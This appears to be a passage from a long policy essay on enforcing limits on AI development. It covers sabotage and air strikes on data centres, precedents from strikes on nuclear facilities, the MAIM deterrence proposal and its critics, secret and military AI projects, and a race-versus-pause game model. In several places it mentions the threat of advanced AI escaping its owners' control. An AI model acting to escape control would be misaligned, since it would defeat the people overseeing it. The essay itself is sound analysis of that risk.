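Cyberattacks look like the safest form of force because they need not kill anyone and the attacker can deny them, but they can spread beyond their target and may provoke retaliation. MIRI cites Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used around 2010 to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges. The usual estimate is that it destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 at the site. Iran replaced them within months and did not go to war. But Stuxnet also spread to computers in other countries, and American officials blamed Iran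 for later attacks on American banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco, where malware wiped about 30,000 computers in 2012. Many analysts saw these attacks as partly retaliation.

An attack on AI computing would be more dangerous if the data centre also processed military communications or early-warning data, because its owner might interpret a sudden failure as preparation for a larger attack. Even if the saboteur only wanted to stop a training run, it could not tell the owner so without giving up deniability. A treaty could at least set limits on sabotage, so that the owner would know what sort of attack to expect.

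Seizing chips is harder to deny. Police can seize them at home, and a navy can seize them at sea if it knows which ship to stop, but taking them from a data centre in an unwilling country means sending soldiers across a border. Even stopping ships can be dangerous. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Some crew members said the captain considered firing it.

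### Air strikes on a nuclear power

An air strike on a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power. The Modern War Institute expects most of both countries' data centres to be inside their own borders, which gives them some protection. An attacker using aircraft might first have to destroy radars and air defence missiles. It might also have to hit many sites, because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume training elsewhere.

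The defenders would have minutes to judge what was happening. They would not know whether the incoming missiles carried conventional warheads, or whether the attack would stop at the data centres or go on to hit their command posts and nuclear forces. A public statement from the attacker might help if it arrived in time. But MIRI's draft would let the attacker delay the statement for security reasons, and a government that already thought its rival was lying would have little reason to believe it.

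The promise not to retaliate offers less protection than it seems to. A country that never joined has not made it, and a member that considers itself innocent can say that the attack was not "measured", so the promise does not apply. The promise would probably do more to keep the target's allies out of the fighting than to restrain the target.

Enforcers also face pressure to attack early, because a finished model can be copied onto a few storage drives. Bombing a data center after training might destroy the chips but leave copies of the model intact. But an attack before training would rest on weaker evidence, so it would be more likely to result from a false alarm.

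Nuclear-armed countries sometimes attack each other with conventional weapons without starting a nuclear war. In May 2025, India fired missiles into Pakistan after gunmen murdered tourists in Kashmir. Pakistan hit back almost immediately. Within four days, each country had attacked the other's air bases, and then they agreed a ceasefire. Pakistan's response suggests that a country attacking a nuclear power can't count on it not to retaliate. The conflict is also an imperfect guide to a strike on an AI project, because neither country was trying to destroy something that the other's leaders believed would decide the future balance of power.

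Whether a strike reduces the total risk of catastrophe depends on more than the danger of the project. Suppose that the accusation is true with probability *q*, that a real project would cause a catastrophe with probability *r*, and that a strike would prevent this, and not merely postpone it, with probability *s*. If the strike would start a nuclear war with probability *w*, and we count that war as equally catastrophic, the strike lowers the risk only if

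*q* × *r* × *s* > *w*.

With invented values of 80, 25 and 50 per cent on the left-hand side, the attacker could tolerate a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war. If the accusation rested on a single flag that was only 8 per cent likely to be correct, the attacker could tolerate a 1 per cent chance. Yudkowsky would put *r* near 100 per cent and would count a nuclear war as much less bad than extinction, so he would accept a far higher *w*. Governments that accepted MIRI's rules but not his estimates could reach opposite decisions about the same data centre.

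### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Armed forces have recently attacked data centres, though for reasons other than enforcing a slowdown of AI development. In early March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Amazon reported structural damage and power loss, and in some places the water used to fight fires caused further damage.

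The attacks disabled two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's cloud region in the Emirates. Banks, payment companies and delivery apps reported disruption. Amazon warned that repairs would take a long time and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Iran's semi-official Fars news agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to expose how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities.

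Iran's attacks on Amazon did not enforce an AI limit. No agreement limited what the company could train, and Iran did not accuse it of training a forbidden model or demand that it stop. The attacks also came during a war, so they don't show whether a similar strike in peacetime would start one.

They are better evidence about the targets. A data centre is a large, fragile building full of electrical equipment, and fairly cheap drones can put it out of action. It may also serve thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the attacker's complaint. A site used only for training would have fewer such customers, but a government hiding a forbidden run might deliberately put it in a data centre that also serves banks and hospitals. A developer with spare chips in another country could also move a forbidden run there, as Amazon advised its customers to do with their own work.

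### What strikes on nuclear facilities achieved

Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran to stop those countries from building weapons, with widely differing results.

| Strike | Delay gained | Retaliation | Later behaviour of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Disputed | None at the time | Expanded a secret weapons programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Apparently permanent | None | Hid the evidence and is not known to have rebuilt |
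| Iran, 2025 | Estimates from months to about two years | Missiles at Israel and an American base | Restricted inspections |

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. The reactor was French-built and subject to international inspection, so Iraq would have had trouble using it secretly to make plutonium. Saddam Hussein, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate, but Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the strike gave Iraq's drifting nuclear weapons programme the urgency and political backing it had lacked. By a common estimate, the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000.

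Yudkowsky claims that without the strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. That is possible, but by then the secret programme that followed the strike was perhaps a few years from a bomb. Allied aircraft missed much of the programme in the 1991 war because their planners did not know it existed. Inspectors found and dismantled it after the war.

The best precedent for using force is Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007, which destroyed a nearly complete reactor that North Korea had helped to build in the eastern desert. Syria denied that it had been a reactor, bulldozed the site and did not retaliate. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, partly so that President Assad could ignore it without humiliation. MIRI's draft would forbid such silence because it requires a public statement. A statement would help outsiders check whether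 an attack was legitimate, but it would also make it harder for the target's leaders to avoid retaliating.

Syria also depended on foreign help that it could not easily replace, and civil war broke out less than four years later. A country that had smuggled in its chips would be similarly vulnerable, because the embargo would keep it from buying replacements for whatever was bombed. China can make its own chips and train its own engineers, so it is closer to Iraq in this respect.

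The attack on Iran in June 2025 was much larger and led to a war, though both sides kept it within limits. Israel struck first, and nine days later American bombers attacked the buried enrichment plant at Fordow and two other sites. Israeli and American attacks killed about 1,000 people in Iran. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It also fired at an American base in Qatar, but gave warning first, and a ceasefire followed the next day.

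An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the first attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade because Iran suspended cooperation with them. In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, this time with aims well beyond the nuclear programme. MIRI's draft would prohibit a war for regime change, but the governments already fighting would decide when to stop.

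MIRI also cites Operation Desert Fox, a four-day American and British bombing campaign in December 1998 in support of inspections that Iraq had obstructed. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let inspectors back in for almost four years. Scher and colleagues say their precedents show that such measures are politically possible, not that they work.

None of these targets had nuclear weapons. In 1994, the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon, but it expected a war on the Korean peninsula to cause enormous casualties and negotiated instead. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. No government has tried to disarm a nuclear-armed country by bombing it.

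### Whether a threat can make force unnecessary

Supporters of armed enforcement want the threat of force to deter forbidden projects without a series of air strikes. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky compares the threat to the police power behind taxation. People pay because they know what will happen if they refuse, so the police seldom need to use force. He thinks wars often begin because one side misunderstands what the other will fight for. One of his examples is Hitler, who on one view misread polite British warnings about Poland in 1939.

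The argument has a sound basis, because a government considering a forbidden project has to weigh the possible gains against the chance of losing its data centres, and an advance warning can change its decision. But the government must believe the warning. Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939, but Hitler had reason to doubt that it would fight, because it had given way over Czechoslovakia six months earlier. Clear language cannot fully solve that problem. A nuclear-armed violator may think the enforcers are bluffing because carrying out the threat would be so dangerous for them.

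The strikes on nuclear facilities are a biased sample for testing this reply, because a strike is unnecessary when the threat of one works. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq, though it also wanted relief from sanctions. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran had also stopped designing nuclear weapons in 2003, under international pressure. Fear of attack may have contributed to both decisions.

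Syria hardly tests the reply, because Israel said nothing about the reactor before destroying it. Israeli officials had voiced alarm about Iraq's reactor, and saboteurs had damaged parts for it in France, but Israel issued no public ultimatum. Iran received explicit warnings for decades, and in 2025 Trump set a two-month deadline for an agreement. Iran kept enriching uranium, although the threat may have helped keep it from building a bomb.

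A threat also works only if complying makes the target safe. Israel attacked Iran while the United States and Iran had another round of talks scheduled, and American intelligence agencies had judged three months earlier that Iran was not building a weapon. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his weapons programme, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons. To address this concern, MIRI's draft requires attacks to stop once the danger has gone. But a country that leaves the agreement would have to give up its large chip clusters and could still be attacked, so it would need to trust its former partners a great deal.

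Even a threat that usually works may fail over a long ban. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that someone would defy it and force the members to strike, the chance of at least one strike in 30 years would be

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45 per cent.

If one strike in 20 led to nuclear war, a first strike alone would add about 2.3 percentage points of risk over the period. These figures are invented. Someone who expects unrestrained AI to kill everyone would consider the added risk small by comparison. A government that put the AI danger at only a few per cent would consider it much larger, and its doubts would also make its threats less credible.

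## Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

States could also slow each other's AI development without a treaty and, at least at first, without a council or inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence without trying to stop it. Each would threaten to disable the other's most dangerous projects, and both would hold back because they took the threats seriously. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

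A state would have to fear that a rival with superintelligence might dominate it, or might lose control of the superintelligence and endanger everyone. The state could therefore want to stop the rival's project whether or not it expected the project to succeed.

The paper predicts that great powers will behave this way anyway, and recommends that they make the standoff as stable as they can. Critics complain that it doesn't clearly separate the two claims.

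### How MAIM would work

The paper's highest priority is to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A country that managed this might turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one. Merely using AI as a research assistant would not count as an intelligence recursion.

For the threat of sabotage to work, a state must be able to see roughly what its rival is building and disable the project in time. The rival must know roughly what would provoke an attack, and both must be able to stop the confrontation before it becomes a general war.

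The escalation ladder is meant to help with the last problem. A state would begin by covertly interfering with a training project, then move to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and, in the extreme, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and shows that the threat is real.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends steps to keep the standoff stable. It says governments should discuss which projects they would consider intolerable and explain how they would respond. They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. They should also open their projects to some inspection, so that rivals need not rely on spies. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the earlier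 paper, argues that states will not accept inspections without a strong reason and that fear of sabotage would give them one. On this view, a verified agreement would grow out of MAIM.

### How likely it is to slow AI

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) slows AI by six months or more. He considers the case where the United States leads, and multiplies the probabilities of three claims. The first is that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 per cent). The second is that, given this belief, China attacks American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months (60 per cent). The third is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

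Delaney's figures also imply probabilities for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

By his own definitions, the last two rows both include a six-month delay, so the probability of that delay is 42 per cent, not 25. The 25 per cent is better read as the chance that the United States gives way. The 17 per cent is the main concern about enforcement, because two nuclear powers would then be in a confrontation that neither had agreed to end. All three inputs are one researcher's guesses, and they don't separate cases where a threat alone is enough from cases where China has to carry it out.

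Russia might resort to sabotage sooner than China. As Delaney points out, Russia has little hope of competing in AI, so it would lose less if everyone sabotaged everyone else.

### Red lines and what a rival can see

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests the proposal against a list of conditions for successful deterrence and finds that the red line is its greatest weakness. A company can automate its research gradually, handing slightly more of the work to AI each month, so that no single month gives a rival a good reason to attack. A model trained to write ordinary software may also turn out to be good at AI research. A foreign government would have to judge all of this from a distance, when even developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be. Improvements after training can also add abilities that early tests missed.

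AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, adds that spies and satellites can follow chips and data centres but may miss progress that comes from new algorithms. Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1, whose release in January 2025 surprised American officials and AI developers. He also imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and the United States mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence. Spying to follow a rival's progress would also look much like spying to steal its work.

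Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state can't threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect one. It could instead threaten something unrelated to the suspicious project, but that would be closer to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require a precise red line. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Governments could clarify their limits through regular talks, and a rival would learn from the first, minor acts of sabotage that it had gone too far. They also say that in most projections a recursion takes months or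 years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. If someone brings down the American power grid, the government knows it has happened, and the only uncertainty is how it will respond. Under MAIM, a government may not know whether the forbidden event has happened. Talks could considerably reduce uncertainty about how a government would respond, but reducing uncertainty about whether the event has happened would require access to the rival's laboratories.

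### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and argue that most of them are absent or doubtful in MAIM. The most important differences are below.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a rival's project has become too dangerous |
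| Visibility | Early-warning systems can see missiles coming | Dangerous research may look like ordinary work |
| Timing | The victim can respond after the attack | The attacker must act before the project succeeds |
| Effect | Almost certain devastation | A delay of uncertain length |
| Accidents | Warheads do not launch themselves | An advanced AI might escape its owner's control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Governments have not adopted the idea |

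Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this comparison unfair. MAD depends on retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project beforehand, which they liken to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur therefore does not need to survive a first strike, and sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. They also ask less of MAIM than of MAD, since it has to hold only for some years, until states can move to something more stable.

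This answers several of the seven points but concedes the one that matters most for stability. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace rested on each side knowing that a first strike was futile because the victim could always hit back, whereas under MAIM each side relies on being able to strike first.

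A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show what is lost. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success is at least

*V* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π,

where π is the chance of success, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and *I* the cost of trying. The formula assumes that a state which does nothing is safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that π is 0.5, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. The gain would have to be at least 102.

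The same formula applies to a state considering a bid for superintelligence under MAIM. If sabotage stops the bid, the state loses the project rather than its cities. If *D* is therefore 5 and the other values are unchanged, a gain of 7 is enough to make the bid worthwhile. Sabotage would have to defeat about 94 per cent of bids to raise the required gain back to 102. It therefore has to work nearly every time to match the deterrent effect of nuclear retaliation on an attacker with an even chance of success.

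Even *D* = 5 may be too high. In a critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

Waiting is also risky, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A country that comes second may be dominated by the winner, or suffer along with the winner if the AI escapes control. If coming second causes a loss of *K*, the required gain falls by *K*/π. In the example with *D* = 5, any *K* above 3.5 makes a bid worthwhile even if winning brings no other benefit. A state that trusts MAIM to hold back its rival can treat *K* as near zero, so the arrangement could sustain itself once both sides believe in it, but could collapse quickly if one of them stopped believing.

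### Whether sabotage could stop a project

Abecassis doubts that anything short of war would work nearly every time. A developer can resume a disrupted training run from a saved version, and even Stuxnet damaged only a small share of the centrifuges it could have reached. He has also taken part in war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. He admits that this is a small sample, and players in a game do not face real losses, but the results fit his argument. If sabotage only causes delay, an attacker that wants to deter must threaten broader punishment, which is much more likely to start a war.

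Mazarr, of RAND, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that even states with strong cyber forces have rarely caused severe, targeted damage by cyberattack, including in wartime.

Defenders of the proposal can point out that AI development still depends on very large data centres and a few equipment suppliers, and that its security is lax. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block equipment supplies for months or years, and that a developer could not remove all these weaknesses without falling behind. A rival determined to go ahead would at least have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it and reveal its intentions. One defender, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's post, suggests that stealing a model could also count as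 sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries without destroying anything.

These replies make a good case that threats could slow a project. But Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival ignored the threats and fortified its project, states could "justifiably consider sober next steps". The two do not say what those steps would be, and by that stage the milder forms of sabotage would already have failed.

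### The pressure to act early

Mazarr notes that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack. A rival that fears this will want to strike well before the danger is certain.

In Arnold's account, each of two rival governments expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. Rehman, Mazarr and their colleague Karl Mueller warned that two governments watching each other closely could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

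Fear of escalation could deter states from sabotaging rival AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney cite an American warning that a damaging cyberattack on the United States might bring a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of warning to defend ambiguous red lines, but Wildeford and Delaney draw the opposite lesson, that China may accept an American lead rather than risk nuclear retaliation. MAIM would then be less likely to start a war, but also less likely to slow AI.

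Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers created by the AI race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, they say, would tempt states to attack even if nobody had named the standoff, while talks and a known escalation ladder would at least make states' behaviour more predictable. This is a fair defence of the talks but a weaker one of the threats, since governments could hold the same talks while promising not to attack.

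Mazarr would have them do that. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so there may be no moment at which a rival is about to gain total control. When he wrote, he saw little sign that leaders in either Washington or Beijing feared such a moment. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise treats MAIM as an example of hype about military AI. But Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter as much as reality, and leaders who believed in a sudden leap could still act on that belief.

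### Exposed or protected data centres

MAIM requires each country to leave its most valuable AI projects open to attack. Delaney argues that someone who preferred MAIM to an American race would want the United States to put its data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could see what it was doing and stop it without missiles. Someone who preferred the race would want the United States to harden its data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

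American security experts are mostly moving towards protecting AI projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI, with economic sanctions among the possible responses. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, and having both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also written for RAND, favours resilience over any attempt to restrict the pace of AI.

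A country with well-protected data centres has less to fear from a surprise attack, so it is under less pressure to attack first. But hidden and scattered data centres are also much harder for inspectors to count. A government that followed Mazarr's advice would therefore make sabotage less tempting but a later treaty harder to verify. Leaving data centres exposed is also risky, because criminals and other states could exploit the same weaknesses to steal models, which would spread the technology that MAIM is meant to contain.

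Abecassis suggests moving the red line instead. States could threaten to act against new factories for advanced chips, or against large concentrations of chips, long before anyone had trained a dangerous model. Both are easier to see than automated research, and a state that found a violation would have more time for diplomacy before attacking. But this would slow AI development much more broadly, holding up useful AI as well, and a government might find the threat harder to justify because the danger was still remote.

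### Deterrence compared with a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing to AGI and think deterrence deserves serious consideration, but they do not claim it is safer than racing. They expect cyber defences to improve, partly because AI systems will find and fix flaws in software. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a deterrer would have only missiles left, and a false alarm could then lead to nuclear war.

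Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that MAIM could last. Sabotage would have fewer obvious targets as the compute needed for advanced AI shrank. They consider eventual escalation quite plausible if the rivals had not reduced their threats to each other by then.

An AI race could also lead to nuclear war. AI might help one side find the other's missiles and submarines, or lead the other side to believe that it could. Faster military decisions would leave less time to correct mistakes, and governments in a hurry would put less effort into calming crises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that both deterrence and a race raise the risk of escalation, but that they cannot determine which is worse.

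They are equally unsure about the effect on misaligned AI. Deterrence would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced systems, but it might also encourage each country to build AI that is good at gaining power over an adversary, which would be dangerous if the AI escaped control. Governments would probably want such systems in a race too, so it is unclear how much harm deterrence would add.

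## Work that moves to secret, military or exempt projects

A limit on AI development also changes who develops AI. If the most careful companies stop and others continue, advanced AI may arrive later but be built by less careful developers. Work can continue in countries that never joined an agreement, in secret programmes run by countries that did, or in military projects that the rules exempt.

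### Countries outside the agreement

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. A slowdown in the United States alone would therefore leave about a quarter of the capacity unrestricted, and a joint American and Chinese halt would leave about a tenth. The paper argues that middle-sized powers could build frontier models if they pooled their resources. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about the AI Futures Project's proposed US–China agreement, says that no other country can really do much with AI.

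A coalition with a tenth of the world's chips might not fall very far behind. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, the best guess in Epoch AI's essay, a developer with a tenth of the compute can reach a given capability one year later than the leader would have. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the delay is about two years. The delay would be longer if the coalition struggled to bring its chips together, or if it needed large experiments to find better algorithms.

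Bostrom fears that displaced work will end up with less scrupulous developers. That depends on which countries stay out of the slowdown. A European partnership that stayed out would still have its own courts, newspapers and regulators. But a government might refuse to join because it wants AI for military dominance, or because it hopes to attract companies that find the rules elsewhere too strict. Those companies would leave behind the evaluators and safety requirements they had at home, and foreign inspectors would have no right to follow them. If the host government already faced little opposition, the AI systems built there could make it even harder to remove.

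The Secure Chips Agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would deny advanced chips to any country whose regulation of frontier AI is not internationally certified. This would put much more pressure on countries that import their chips than on those that make their own or already have enough.

### Secret programmes run by members

Researchers on a secret project can read published safety research, but they cannot ask outside evaluators to test their model, and they cannot warn other developers about a failure. Their managers may also think each extra month of testing increases the risk of discovery. Few officials would know about the project, so legislators could not cut its budget and judges could not review it. If it succeeded, those officials would control a system that the rest of their government did not know about.

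The essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* raises the concern that cheaters would be "adversely selected for recklessness". A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to keep the agreement even when it could get away with breaking it, so the governments most likely to cheat are those that worry least about safety.

Close cooperation between governments does not remove this problem. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader proposed permanently stationing Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, while restricting what scientists could publish. Another pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other knowing.

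### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best-documented case of a government cheating on a treaty on this scale. In April 1972 the Soviet Union, the United States and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in November 1969. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Soviet leaders decided at some point between 1969 and 1971 to build a huge new programme that would use genetic engineering. It violated international law for more than 20 years. *Biohazard*, by Alibek, a former senior manager of the programme, describes more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

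American restraint did little to reassure the Soviet side. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were being converted for cancer research, and he complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author that the KGB had told them all that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known otherwise but may not have told the people below them.

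Some of the pressure came from scientists who wanted funding. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's and presented genetic engineering as a source of weapons. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs, but one weapon would get full support. The quotation may be apocryphal, though several former colleagues said he had no personal interest in weapons research. AI researchers could face a similar incentive if a slowdown closed civilian projects and left military ones open.

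The secrecy also reduced safety. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not investigate the real cause until after the Soviet Union collapsed. The case offers no evidence about coups, because the Communist Party's leaders already had nearly complete power.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a poor test of an AI agreement with inspectors. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the treaty has no formal system for verifying compliance. Germs also need far less equipment than frontier AI, and they could not help design better weapons, as AI might help design better AI. Nor did the convention drive the Soviet work underground, since that work had already been secret for decades. But the programme shows that a government may sign a ban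 while expanding what it forbids, and that a rival's compliance may not persuade it to stop.

### National-security exemptions

An exempt project doesn't have to hide from its own government, so it can be much larger than a covert one. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that an American national project could bring forward the growth of training compute by about two years. A congressional advisory commission recommended such a project in November 2024. The armed forces would also have partners ready, since defence contractors are already working with leading AI companies on military uses of frontier models (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026).

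Governments could protect AI models from theft better than companies can. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that developers may be unable to stop foreign states from stealing their models without government help. But the paper warns that a centralised project run with too little caution could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

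Secrecy makes it harder to check whether a project is being careful. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how nuclear physicists began withholding their own results before the American government made secrecy a formal system. Classifying AI research could likewise keep dangerous findings from rogue groups, but it would also keep safety researchers from examining the models. Bostrom adds that alignment work in a military project might be less competent. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that some AI experts have pledged never to work for the American defence department, so some of the people best able to do alignment work there would refuse. It also quotes an official commission that found the department too slow and bureaucratic, so an exempt project might waste much of its head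 start.

The danger of a coup is greatest if an exemption leaves the armed forces with the only frontier AI in the country. In open competition, several companies have models of similar strength, and any of them can refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Department of War. A department that built its own models would not need a company's consent. A president attempting a self-coup would need the loyalty of only the few people who ran the system, while civilian rivals were legally limited to weaker models. Legislative committees with security clearances could provide some protection if they had the power to stop the project and staff who understood the technology.

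Bostrom thinks a well-verified international ban on all new frontier systems might avoid some of these risks, because it would allow no military exception. Governments may insist on an exception anyway. Each would then have to assume that the others were using their exempt projects to pursue whatever the treaty prohibited elsewhere.

### Why partial compliance is unstable

A secret project gains little advantage while many rivals are also improving their models. If all the others stop, it can overtake them even if it progresses slowly. The more everyone else slows down, the more a party can gain from breakout, which means cheating on an agreement or leaving it to rush to a forbidden capability.

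Partial compliance can be less stable than either a full halt or an open race, because enough developers have stopped for a cheat to take the lead, while enough are still working to make the others doubt that stopping is safe. A government may cheat out of ambition or because it fears that someone else already is. It might also openly leave the agreement and use its monitored chips for forbidden work. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose criticism appears in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, calls this restrained computing power "dry tinder".

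*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no rational state would accept the risk of another state cheating on a pause, because nobody could punish a cheat that had already gained a decisive advantage. A commenter replied that a state that cheated and lost control of its AI would lose as well. The author agreed that this would make cheating a gamble, but still thought pausing was the worse choice.

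### When self-interest favours a halt

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this disagreement using a game between two states. Each chooses once whether to race or pause. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it builds superintelligence first and safely, and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both get −*C*. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly but with no risk of catastrophe.

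A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* > *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))*L* / (1 − *s*) − 1, with *B* = (1 − *s*) / σ.

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), *L* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and σ measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with σ at 0.1, *C* must exceed 1.6. If the rival races, pausing makes sense only when *C* exceeds 8.9.

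Between those two values the game has two stable outcomes, a mutual halt and a mutual race. These are one state's expected payoffs when *C* is 3:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| State races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

A state that cheats while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, but it also creates a danger that would not exist if both paused, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If one state does cheat, the other does better by cheating too. A state would therefore pause only if it were at least 48 per cent confident that its rival would. That threshold would be 79 per cent if *C* were 2 and 20 per cent if *C* were 5.

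Unequal rivals behave differently. If the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning when both states adopt the same policy, it does best to pause whatever the weaker state does. The weaker state still races unless *C* is above 3.9, because the leader's pause gives it a chance it would not otherwise have.

The result depends on assuming that the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman did not allow this, and with *C* no higher than 1 the equal rivals above would both race. The result also depends on pausing being completely safe. If a pause cut the risk only from 15 to 10 per cent but slowed the state just as much, *C* would have to exceed about 6 before a mutual halt was stable. In the game, a pause means slow, perfectly careful development, which is very different from a ban on building superintelligence.

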